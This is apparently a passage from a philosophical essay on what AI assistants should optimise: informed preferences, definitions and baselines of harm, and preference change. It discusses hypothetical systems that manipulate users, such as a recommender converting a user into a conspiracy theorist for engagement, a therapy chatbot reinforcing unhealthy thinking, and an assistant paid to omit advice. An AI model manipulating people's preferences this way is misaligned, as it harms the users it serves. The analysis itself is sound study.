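The childless woman could ask parents, but their attachment to their children affects what they say, as Harman's examples showed. She can still learn a good deal about how having children affects money, sleep and health, and ask herself whether she wants to become someone with different priorities. Paul suggests treating the decision partly as a choice about whether to discover what the new life is like. These are sensible ways to decide, but they don't establish what she would want if she knew everything, and there may be no fact about that.

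### A target that nobody observes

For an AI system, learning an informed preference means predicting what someone would want in a situation that never occurs. Harsanyi calls informed preferences theoretical constructs, which nobody can observe directly. An assistant can test a small extrapolation by telling Ron about the medicines and seeing whether he changes his request. It cannot give Alice perfect self-knowledge and then watch what she orders, so no later evidence would reveal a wrong prediction about her choice.

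Railton's theory offers some help. He thinks facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear liquids good for him, and the wishes of his advisor, Lonnie-Plus, only reflect those facts. An assistant could therefore learn about dehydration without modelling an ideal Lonnie. But it would probably have to ask what an informed Alice would want in order to decide which facts about her make an evening's pleasure worth more or less than her health.

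Someone also has to choose the idealising procedure. *On the limits of idealized values* lists many candidates, including full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, a long process of argument, the removal of biases, and greater will power or empathy. These could easily give different answers about the burger. Alice might order the salad if she had unlimited will power, but decide that a bad week justifies a treat if she had more sympathy for herself. Choosing between the procedures is a value judgement, or another normative assumption in the terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. In practice, the developers are likely to make it.

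Yudkowsky responds by treating the first procedure as provisional. Depending on people's extrapolated wishes, the AI could rewrite the procedure, replace it or shut down. This would help guard against a bad first choice. But he accepts that the programmers still have to choose a starting point, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures.

Yudkowsky's advice about ordinary human help is more modest. A person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and should accept the friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. This would also be a good default for an assistant that orders dinner. Yudkowsky does not extend it to a genie that could grant a catastrophic wish, because explaining the danger and then obeying would not count as helping.

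### Standards and values instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They point out, as de Font-Reaulx did, that a ranking leaves out a person's reasons. Some values are also hard to compare, so a person may have no complete ranking to discover. They regard informed preferences as a partial remedy, which helps when someone lacks information but not when their values change without their becoming better informed. They think a learned reward function can be good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries.

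Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to hold each AI system to standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have agreed on. A good general assistant would not presume to know exactly what its user wants. If the user faced a hard choice, such as choosing a career, it would help them understand the options without claiming to know which was best. It would recognise that a person's values can matter more than an immediate request, and it would refuse to help someone directly harm others. They point out that RLHF already works partly this way, because raters often judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally want it.

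*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems and institutions should use "thick" models of value. It objects that a ranking of preferences mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. Economists and philosophers have tried to filter out distorted preferences by asking what a person would want with full information, but the paper replies that nothing in the preferences themselves determines what counts as "full information". It also considers written principles inadequate, because an instruction to be helpful doesn't determine whether an assistant should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

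A thick model specifies what kind of thing a value is and how values relate to one another, without deciding which ones people should hold. In a method called moral graph elicitation, a language model interviews people about a difficult case and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing. One case is how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants initially wanted it to quote the Bible against abortion, but on reflection they cared about things such as giving her a chance to talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph.

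Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence that people with different politics can accept such a process, but it does not show that the answers helped anyone in the girl's position. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

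Both alternatives still need a way to tell whether an assistant served a particular user well. A doctor can follow every professional standard and still prescribe something that does not work for the patient, so someone has to check whether the patient recovers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, though they treat this as separate from learning how to assist. In moral graph elicitation, judging that someone would become wiser by adopting a value resembles judging what they would want under better conditions. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether an assistant is helping someone think through a decision or subtly manipulating them.

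A defender of role standards could answer that they at least reduce how much the assistant has to know. An assistant that explains Alice's options and leaves the decision to her does not need to know whether the burger would be good for her. That is an advantage, but to choose which options and facts to mention, the assistant still needs some idea of what matters to her.

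## Worse off than what: baselines and definitions of harm

To judge whether taking an assistant's advice left a person worse off, we need a measure of how well their life is going and something to compare it with, such as their life before the advice or the life they would have had without it. People who agree about the measure can still disagree about the comparison, and it is easy to mistake a disagreement about one for a disagreement about the other.

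### Measuring how well a life goes

Tom, a hypothetical man, talks to a companion chatbot every evening. Over two years he has stopped answering his friends' messages, and they have stopped writing to him. He is sincerely content. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, which give different answers about whether Tom is worse off. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces this division to Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* and proposes replacing it with a more detailed one.

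*Hedonism* is the view that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham valued a pleasure by its length and intensity, so on his view Tom's life is going better if his evenings are more pleasant than before and the rest of his life is no more painful. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are also better in kind, and a follower of Mill might rank the pleasures of friendship above those of chatting with a machine. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, Mill judged which of two pleasures was better in kind by which one people choose after experiencing both. Tom has experienced both, and he chose the chatbot. Mill's follower could say that Tom is no longer a competent judge, but would then need another reason to think that friendship is the better pleasure.

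On *desire-fulfilment theories*, a life goes better the more the person's desires come true. If Tom wants someone to care about him, and the chatbot does not care about anyone, he lacks what he wants however content he is, but if he only wants pleasant conversation, he has it. On an informed-desire theory, the desires that count are the ones he would have if he knew how those friendships might have turned out.

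According to *objective-list theories*, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Friendship is on most lists, so Tom has lost something that matters. Enjoyment is usually on the list too, so someone still has to weigh his loss against his gain.

The best-known objection to hedonism uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests they want to have friends and not just to feel as if they did. Objective-list theories face the opposite objection, that it is odd to tell a contented man his life is going badly because he lacks something he doesn't miss.

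A company that judges its chatbot by user satisfaction is using a measure close to hedonism, perhaps without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about psychologists who study happiness by asking people how content they are. Recording contentment and friendships separately would be better, because people with different theories of well-being could then draw their own conclusions from the same figures. *What it means for an event to harm* distinguishes harm in some respect from harm overall, and people who disagree about whether Tom is worse off overall may still agree that he is worse off in his friendships.

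### Before, otherwise, or simply badly off

Suppose we agree that losing his friends made Tom's life worse. Whether the chatbot harmed him is a further question, which philosophers have answered in roughly three ways:

- On the *temporal* account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they were before.
- On the *counterfactual* account, an event harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition.
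- On *non-comparative* accounts, an event harms a person if it puts them in a bad state, whatever state they were in before or would otherwise have been in. For the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, a bad state is one that clashes severely with the person's own will. For Elizabeth Harman, who also wrote about the young mother, examples include pain, disease and disability.

If Tom had just moved to a town where he knew nobody, he might have lost touch with his friends anyway. He would be worse off than before, but the chatbot might have spared him two lonely years.

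Three cases from this literature test the accounts. In the first, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. In the second, a thief steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before a different thief would have taken them. In the third, surgery slows a patient's incurable disease, and a year later he is sicker than on the day of the operation but less sick than he would have been without the surgery.

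| Case | Worse off than before? | Worse off than otherwise? | In a bad state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin does not get the golf clubs | No | Yes | No |
| Bob loses his clubs to the quicker thief | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Surgery slows the patient's decline | Yes | No | Yes |

Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that nobody harmed Robin or the patient. None of the columns matches those verdicts.

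A defender of the counterfactual account could accept that Batman harmed Robin and say that such harm is usually innocent. But this sense of "harm" is too weak to support a rule against harming people, because everyone would break the rule by keeping most of what they own. A defender of the temporal account could compare the patient's condition with how the disease would have left him, but the counterfactual account already makes that comparison.

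Harman has a better reply about the surgery. She thinks that harming someone means *causing* a bad state, and the surgeon only prevented a worse one. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, answers with the case of a man who has lost an arm. A wizard gives him a new one, but it hurts when he raises it and often goes numb. The wizard has caused a new and bad state, having a mediocre arm, yet he surely hasn't harmed the man. Rabenberg also argues that people can be harmed without ending up badly off. For example, a brain injury that leaves a genius with average intelligence harms her. An assistant that gradually turned a gifted writer into an average one would raise the same problem for non-comparative accounts.

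The counterfactual account also needs a way to decide what would have happened otherwise. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the account and states it as a comparison with the closest possible world in which the event does not occur. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a problem case for this comparison. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and if he hadn't, he would have sprayed both. Compared with what would have happened, Batman is better off, although the Joker could have left him alone. Similarly, a company could defend an addictive product by pointing out that it would otherwise have released a worse one. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that the comparison should include only relevant alternatives. That would probably exclude the worse product, but people will disagree about which alternatives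 are relevant.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula. An analyst first chooses a *default action*, which serves as the baseline. The harm of what the agent actually did is then:

```
harm  =  average of  max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)
```

The average covers everything that might have happened to this person under the default action, given what did happen. The benefit is defined the same way, with the two utilities swapped. Because of the max, a gain in one possible case cannot cancel a loss in another.

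A variant of their medical example shows what the formula adds. Of 100 patients with a disease, 50 would survive without treatment. Surviving has a utility of 1, dying has a utility of 0, and the default action is no treatment.

| | The 50 who would have died | The 50 who would have lived | Alive | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 30 live, 20 die | 50 live | 80 | 0.3 | 0 |
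| Treatment B | 50 live | 30 live, 20 die | 80 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Both treatments raise the survival rate by 30 percentage points, and in both rows that equals the benefit minus the harm. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds:

```
expected utility − expected utility under the default  =  expected benefit − expected harm
```

An agent that looks only at expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit.

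A clinical trial could not distinguish A from B by counting survivors. With either drug, about 80 per cent of treated patients and 50 per cent of untreated patients would live. Each patient is in only one group, so nobody sees whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. In every 100 treated patients, the number who died but would have lived without treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 20. In the original example, the more dangerous drug kills a fifth of all patients, whether or not they would have recovered without it. Half would have recovered, so the number is 10. Doctors might learn more from how patients died, for instance if the deaths followed a violent reaction to the drug, but some of those patients might have died of the disease anyway.

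The formula also gives the harm to a single patient once the outcome is known. A patient who dies on treatment A would have died without it, so the harm is 0. A patient who dies on treatment B would have lived without it, so the harm is 1. A patient who dies on the drug in the original example had an even chance of surviving untreated, so the harm is 0.5.

### Giving extra weight to harm

Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how averse an agent is to causing harm. Treatment A then scores 0.8 and treatment B scores 0.8 − 0.2λ, so any positive λ favours A.

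They say that doctors systematically prefer the treatment that never kills anyone, which is plausible. But a patient who cares only about surviving, and doesn't know which group she is in, has an 80 per cent chance with either treatment and no reason to prefer A. A hypothetical treatment C would also save all 50 of the patients who would have died, but would kill only 15 of the others. It would leave 85 alive, so she would prefer it to A, yet with λ at 1 it scores 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, below A's 0.80. An agent with that setting would let five more patients in every hundred die to avoid killing 15. Many people think doctors should act this way, but their reasons concern what a doctor may do to a patient, so the extra weight on harm does not measure how well off the patients are.

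Still, avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk, and for an assistant it is often more sensible. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an investor has put $80 into shares. She can expect to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can leave the investment alone, cancel it and return the $80, multiply it by anything up to 20, or make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. A common way to make an agent cautious is to subtract some multiple of the variance, which here is 10,000, from the expected return. If the multiple is 0.004, the scores are:

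```
leave it alone       100 − 40  =  60
make the trade       110 − 40  =  70
cancel                80 −  0  =  80
```

Multiplying the investment scores at most 62.5, so this agent cancels it. No other multiple would make it choose the trade, even though the trade always leaves the investor $10 better off than if the assistant had done nothing. The agent treats market swings as if it had caused them. An agent that penalises harm, with "leave it alone" as the default, counts no harm in the trade but does count harm in cancelling, which would often cost the investor a good return. But λ has to be large, because on these figures an agent with λ below about 12 multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000.

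Training on feedback from people who mark down harmful actions does not guarantee that an agent will avoid needless harm. Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if its score depends only on the circumstances, the agent's action, and what happened afterwards, as with the reward models in RLHF. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the agent choose needlessly harmful actions, even if developers retrained it with the same objective. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and less expected harm. The proof requires only that the person's utility depends to some extent on outcomes and that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default. It does not show how often such changes occur.

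The remedy needs a causal model of what would have happened otherwise, which the trial could not supply. When Richens and colleagues applied their method to trial data on the drug aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose reduced the calculated harm by 90 per cent and the average effect on symptoms by only 2 per cent. However, the 90 per cent figure depends on their assumptions about how the same patients would have fared untreated.

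### Default utilities and actual causes

Beckers and colleagues use causal models too, but they replace the default action with a *default utility*, roughly the level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

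To test for causation, they ask what would have happened under the alternative while holding some other facts fixed. In Bob's case, the slower thief did not in fact take the clubs. If we hold that fixed and suppose the quicker thief had left Bob alone, Bob would still have his clubs, so the quicker thief caused the loss. The same reasoning applies to a man who dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him.

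The definition also gives the usual verdicts on the other two cases. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his outcome is no worse than the default. The patient's outcome is worse than the default of good health, but the surgeon could not have brought about a better one.

These verdicts depend on choosing the right default, and Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing one. If Robin had been a professional golfer's caddy for years and received new clubs every season, keeping them from him would count as harm. A waiter who gets no tip suffers harm in the United States, where he could expect one, but not in much of Europe. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people are disagreeing about. That is fair, but it also means the definition cannot settle the disagreement. The chatbot may have harmed Tom if his default includes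 having friends, but it has not if the default is only a contented life.

Whether an action counts as harm, and what kind, also depends on which alternatives we compare it with. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its makers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence, which injures its driver less badly than the collision would have. On their definition this is harm, because if we hold fixed that the two cars did not collide, the driver would have been unhurt without the swerve. But they don't count it as *strict* harm, since doing nothing would in fact have been worse. The driver replies that the car could have warned him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If we add a warning as an option, and he is right that he would have avoided the obstacle, the harm is strict.

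Richens and colleagues object that the definition classifies some harmless decisions as harmful. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not, so the soldier dies either way. Yet if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved him, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him by staying on the bank.

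Richens and colleagues handle the two thieves by counting only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. They leave out the theft's effect on the slower thief, so the theft counts as a loss to Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to get the answer they want. Richens and colleagues defend the freedom with two cases that have the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a rival from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob from a distance to spare him death by torture. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, but many would say that the shooter did not. This is a strong argument against a single formula for harm. It also means that an analyst needs moral reasons, as well as a causal model, to decide which effects to count.

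### Which assistant to compare with

The choice of baseline matters just as much for ordinary advice. Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's £1,000 deposit. Without an assistant, the tenant would have complained by phone and recovered £200. The assistant that most people use would have drafted a letter that recovered £500. The best advice available was to go to a free dispute service, which would have recovered £900. The assistant the tenant used suggested a similar letter, and he got £500.

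| Baseline | What he would have recovered | The advice counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | £200 | A benefit of £300 |
| A default assistant | £500 | Neutral |
| The best available advice | £900 | A harm of £400 |

Comparing Tom's situation with having no assistant makes sense when the question is whether he should have used one at all. The test is lenient, and becomes more so as people come to depend on the system. Now that Tom has no friends, an evening without the chatbot would be miserable, so every evening with it counts as a benefit. The two years as a whole may still have harmed him, because without the chatbot he might have kept his friends. An analyst who adds up the effects of single conversations would miss this.

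A default assistant is a natural baseline for judging whether a product meets the usual standard, but it can't show whether the standard is itself at fault. If every assistant recommends the letter, the letter harms nobody by this test. Beckers and colleagues similarly object to using a default action as the baseline, because an agent that takes the default never counts as doing harm, however badly things turn out. Richens and colleagues can reply that the analyst can choose another default. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a fatal allergic reaction, Richens and colleagues would compare the treatment with no treatment and find harm.

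If the baseline is the best available advice, nearly all advice is harmful, just as Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs if the baseline is giving them to him. This baseline is more reasonable when the assistant owes the person that advice. Richens and colleagues say that a shop assistant who fails to hand over clubs that Bob has already paid for harms him. Similarly, an assistant that knew about the dispute service but left it out because the landlord's company had paid for the omission would have harmed the tenant, even though he was £300 better off than if he had asked nobody. Anyone who reports that an assistant helps or harms people should therefore name the baseline.

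### Bad gambles and bad luck

Good advice can turn out badly. Suppose two people each ask an assistant what to do with some savings, and the baseline is leaving the money where it is. The figures are invented.

| Advice | Possible gain | Possible loss | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £1,000, with a 95% chance | £2,000, with a 5% chance | £950 | £100 |
| Reckless | £5,000, with a 10% chance | £1,000, with a 90% chance | £500 | £900 |

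The sound advice is worth £850 on average, and the reckless advice costs £400 on average. But someone who takes the sound advice and is unlucky loses £2,000, twice what an unlucky person loses by taking the reckless advice. A lucky person who takes the reckless advice gains £5,000 and may well recommend the assistant to friends.

If we calculate harm after the outcome, we learn how much worse off the person is than they would otherwise have been, which matters if somebody owes them compensation. To judge the advice itself, we need the harm and benefit that the assistant could have expected beforehand. For example, Beckers and colleagues reasonably say that a doctor who prescribed the right medicine harmed a patient who had a very rare reaction to it, but that harm doesn't mean the doctor should prescribe something else to other patients.

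A system that learns from outcomes can confuse bad luck with bad advice, just as a man who had a car inspected before buying it may regret the purchase after a tree falls on it. Averaging over many users removes most of the effect of luck, as long as those who lost money are as likely to respond as those who gained. Averaging works poorly for rare disasters. If some advice ruins one person in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users will probably include no such case, and the advice will look better than it is.

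### Letting users say what harms them

In all these methods, an analyst chooses the measure and the baseline for the user. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) proposes that users should help define what harms them. Auditors usually test a model once, with simulated prompts and no memory of earlier conversations, and look for differences between broad groups such as races or genders. Cha argues that this misses harm that develops as a system adapts to one person, as well as disagreement within a group and changes of mind. For instance, a user might enjoy recommendations for food from her own culture but later find them stereotyped.

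Under the proposal, users could mark a response as harmful during a conversation and explain why if they wished. They could also read other people's descriptions of harm and adopt, edit or reject them, so nobody would have to explain everything from scratch. The system would treat each report as one person's interpretation and use it to shape later responses to that person.

This would add information that no outside analyst has, such as what a user had reasonably expected from the system. But Cha points out that people whose views differ from the system's defaults would have more responses to correct, and might have to reveal more about themselves to do so. People could also misuse the reports, and different users' reports will conflict. Cha leaves open how to handle this and has not tested the proposal.

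Another limit is that Cha considers only harm that people can notice and report feeling bad about. As with regret, this leaves out both Tom, who is content, and the tenant who never hears about the dispute service. Tom might read a former user's account of losing her friends in the same way and recognise himself in it. But he would be free to reject it, and probably would while he is content.

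## Worse off by which preferences, when preferences change

Suppose everyone agrees to compare Tom's life with the one he would have had without the chatbot. In that other life he still sees his friends, and he thinks two years of evenings with a chatbot would be a sad way to live. In his actual life he enjoys the evenings and doesn't miss anyone. Each version of Tom prefers the life he has, so agreeing on the baseline doesn't settle which version's preferences we should use to compare the two lives.

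Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, uses a person's own concept of the good to judge whether they have lived prudently. This runs into the same difficulty, because people's values change throughout their lives, and what they consider good at one time may conflict radically with what they consider good at another.

### The poet and the fox

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, and his AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would dislike being a poet once he became one. Becoming a poet would therefore make him better off by his current preferences but worse off by the preferences he would have as a poet. Telling him that he would dislike it might not change his mind, because he never wanted to be a poet for the sake of happiness.

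Preferences can also shift towards what a person already has. In the fable that gave the philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* its title, a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*. The fox's preference changed without his learning anything about the grapes or deliberately trying to stop wanting them. On Elster's account, one sign of adaptation is that the old desire would return if the grapes came within reach.

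Sen used the same idea to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction, since people who have lived for years in poverty, or under someone else's control, often come to want little. Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme made them aware of it. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should also look at what people are able to do, such as eat properly or leave a bad marriage. By that standard, the women were already badly off before the programme.

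But adapting is often sensible, and the philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has adjusted her desires to what is possible, and few people would say that her pleasure in swimming doesn't count. Yet she might return to running if her knee healed, so by Elster's sign she would belong with the fox. We therefore can't dismiss a preference just because circumstances produced it, and need a way to tell which circumstances make it suspect.

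### A person with several reward functions

In the standard model, a person has one reward function, which scores everything that happens. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate the AI system's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step, the system's action affects both the outside world and the person:

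```
(state, θ, the system's action)   →   (next state, next θ)

score of that step, as judged from θ′   =   R_θ′(state, action, next state)
```

The cognitive state θ′ used to judge an outcome need not be the one the person had at the time. We can ask how the Tom of two years ago would rate last night, or how today's Tom would rate an evening with his old friends.

If one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the system can follow it. If no such policy exists, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*. Someone then has to decide which preferences count, because the model does not determine this.

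Arguably, many of these changes are not changes in preference. A man who starts to believe in a conspiracy may still want what he always wanted, such as to know the truth. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should probably not count as a change of reward function. But they define a person's reward function in each state as what the best available learning method would infer from them in that state, and current methods mix up preferences with beliefs, moods and hunger. Separating them would require knowing how people turn wants into behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot learn this from behaviour alone.

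Another suggestion is to treat θ as part of the state of the world, so that a single reward function covers every case. The most natural version scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. That is one possible answer to which preferences count, and it has serious problems of its own.

### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. The two Bobs score each action as follows:

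| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer, while converted Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he stops believing. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Bob starts in his original state. Over three steps, the totals are:

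| Preferences used to judge | Never show him conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

Judging each step by Bob's preferences at that step favours converting him. The first exposure gives a reward of −100 and every later one gives 100, so the total over H steps is 100(H − 2), compared with 10H for leaving him alone. Conversion gives the higher total when H is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise total engagement have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

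A defender of this standard could say that Bob lives through every step and gets what he wants in all but the first. That would be a good reason to put up with a painful first week at the gym. But this argument assumes that we can add up scores across time, and that 100 points from original Bob count as much as 100 from converted Bob. If the result seems wrong, we might suspect that original Bob hasn't scored his conversion low enough. He could lower his score until it outweighed all the later enjoyment, but converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

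Judging by Bob's final preferences makes the problem worse, because it ignores original Bob's objection. Even with only one step, converting him would score 100, compared with 10 for leaving him alone.

Judging by Bob's initial preferences protects original Bob, but the result depends on what those preferences are. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow changed his mind and asked it to stop, it would convert him again, because it would still be using his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because the system would have kept him giving the same answer. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns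 even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can still change those preferences, and then make the person steadily unhappy by pursuing a goal they no longer have. Derek, for example, initially wants to be a poet, so the system makes him one and keeps him at it. He then rates his life at −10 at every step.

### Eight ways to choose

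Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each one for Bob, who starts in his original state, and for Derek.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Bob | Derek | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet, but stop at the last step | Ignores every earlier objection |
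| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Can lock in a bad starting point or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still cause unwanted changes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, provided the system does not alter how their preferences develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Forbids helpful influence too, and may allow little except doing nothing |
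| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, ignoring all later steps | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Makes the system less capable, and some influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
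| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often allows only doing nothing |

The strangest policy comes from maximizing final reward in Derek's case. The system encourages him to write poetry until the last step and then stops, so he is ambitious when he judges his life and approves of years that he disliked while living them. A developer who asked users for a single rating at the end could reward this policy.

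Natural shifts reward is a compromise that judges people by the preferences they would have developed without the system. It would probably have protected Tom if he would otherwise have kept his friends. But preferences that develop naturally are not always good. If a teenager would have drifted into an extremist group without any help from an AI system, the objective would judge him by that group's values. It also fails Derek, because without the assistant he would have stayed ambitious and still wanted to be a poet.

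The examples are very simple, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers themselves, so the examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The examples also assume the system already knows every reward function and how its actions will change the person. This makes the failures more worrying, because better data about people would not remove them.

### When every possible self has a veto

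The last objective in the table tries to avoid choosing between a person's possible selves. It first requires a policy to be *unambiguously desirable*:

```
for every θ the person could reach:

expected total under the policy, judged by R_θ
        ≥   expected total if the system does nothing, judged by R_θ
```

The system then picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one reward function without being worse by another. So the system may influence someone only if none of the people they might become would rather it had done nothing.

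The test compares every policy with doing nothing, so doing nothing always passes. In Bob's case, it is the only policy that passes. Original Bob gives three steps of being left alone a total of 30, and a single exposure reduces this to −80, so he vetoes it. Converted Bob would give the same three steps −300, but this doesn't affect the result, because a person's possible selves can only block the system from acting, not require it to act.

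Under this rule, the more ways a system could change someone, the more possible selves can veto its actions, including selves that nobody would want the person to become. Suppose an AI tutor could, by behaving badly enough, convince a girl that girls should not study mathematics. The tutor would need the approval of that possible version of her before teaching her algebra. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective is very conservative, and say that if no action passes, developers should perhaps reconsider building the system at all. That seems right for a system that can only spread conspiracy theories, but it is less convincing for education or therapy, which people often use because they want to be changed.

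The rule can also permit influence that looks wrong. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every possible Charlie, judging by his own target, would rather he drank two units than one, so the policy passes. But his rating of his own day falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries about his health and still misses his target. The rule requires every possible Charlie to approve of the extra water, but not of the change from a mildly disappointed Charlie to an anxious one. Carroll and colleagues mark the policy as hard to assess, which seems too lenient.

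### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues use a second story about the same table to test an assumption most readers will have made, that original Bob is the one to trust. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want one.

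Many people would side with energetic Diana, or at least be unsure whether to, since she may have every right to be left alone on her couch. Yet the two cases have the same actions, scores and pattern of change. Suppose a system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the mathematical structure has to recommend the same thing in both cases, so it must get one wrong. The same table could also describe a school teaching a reluctant child to love reading or a cult teaching a reluctant recruit to love its leader.

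One objection is that the model leaves out what makes the cases different. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, while exercise does give people energy, so the two cases would no longer look alike if the model recorded whether the system had lied. This is a good objection to any claim that no evidence could tell education from indoctrination. Carroll and colleagues claim only that the person's reward functions and the way they change may not be enough. They doubt that developers could list every relevant difference in advance for something as varied as a social media feed. Adding "the system lied" to the model also means deciding that lying makes influence illegitimate. Nearly everyone would agree with that, but people would disagree more about flattery, or about a trainer who makes Diana feel guilty.

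Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to let people also score changes in their own preferences. Original Bob might then say that he would mind being turned into a conspiracy theorist far more than he would mind seeing the videos. These scores would capture something important about autonomy, but converted Bob may say that his conversion was the best thing that ever happened to him, and we would again have to decide which Bob to believe.

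### How a life feels to the person leading it

Philosophers have looked for a principled way to make that decision. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who knows that whether she marries or stays single, she will prefer the other. In another case, a philosopher can teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he chooses.

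Bykvist shows that two principles that both sound right can contradict each other in such cases. One is that a life is good for someone exactly when she favours it while leading it. The other is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, that life is better for her. In the following case, a positive number means that she favours the life and a negative number that she is against it:

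| | Her attitude to life A | Her attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
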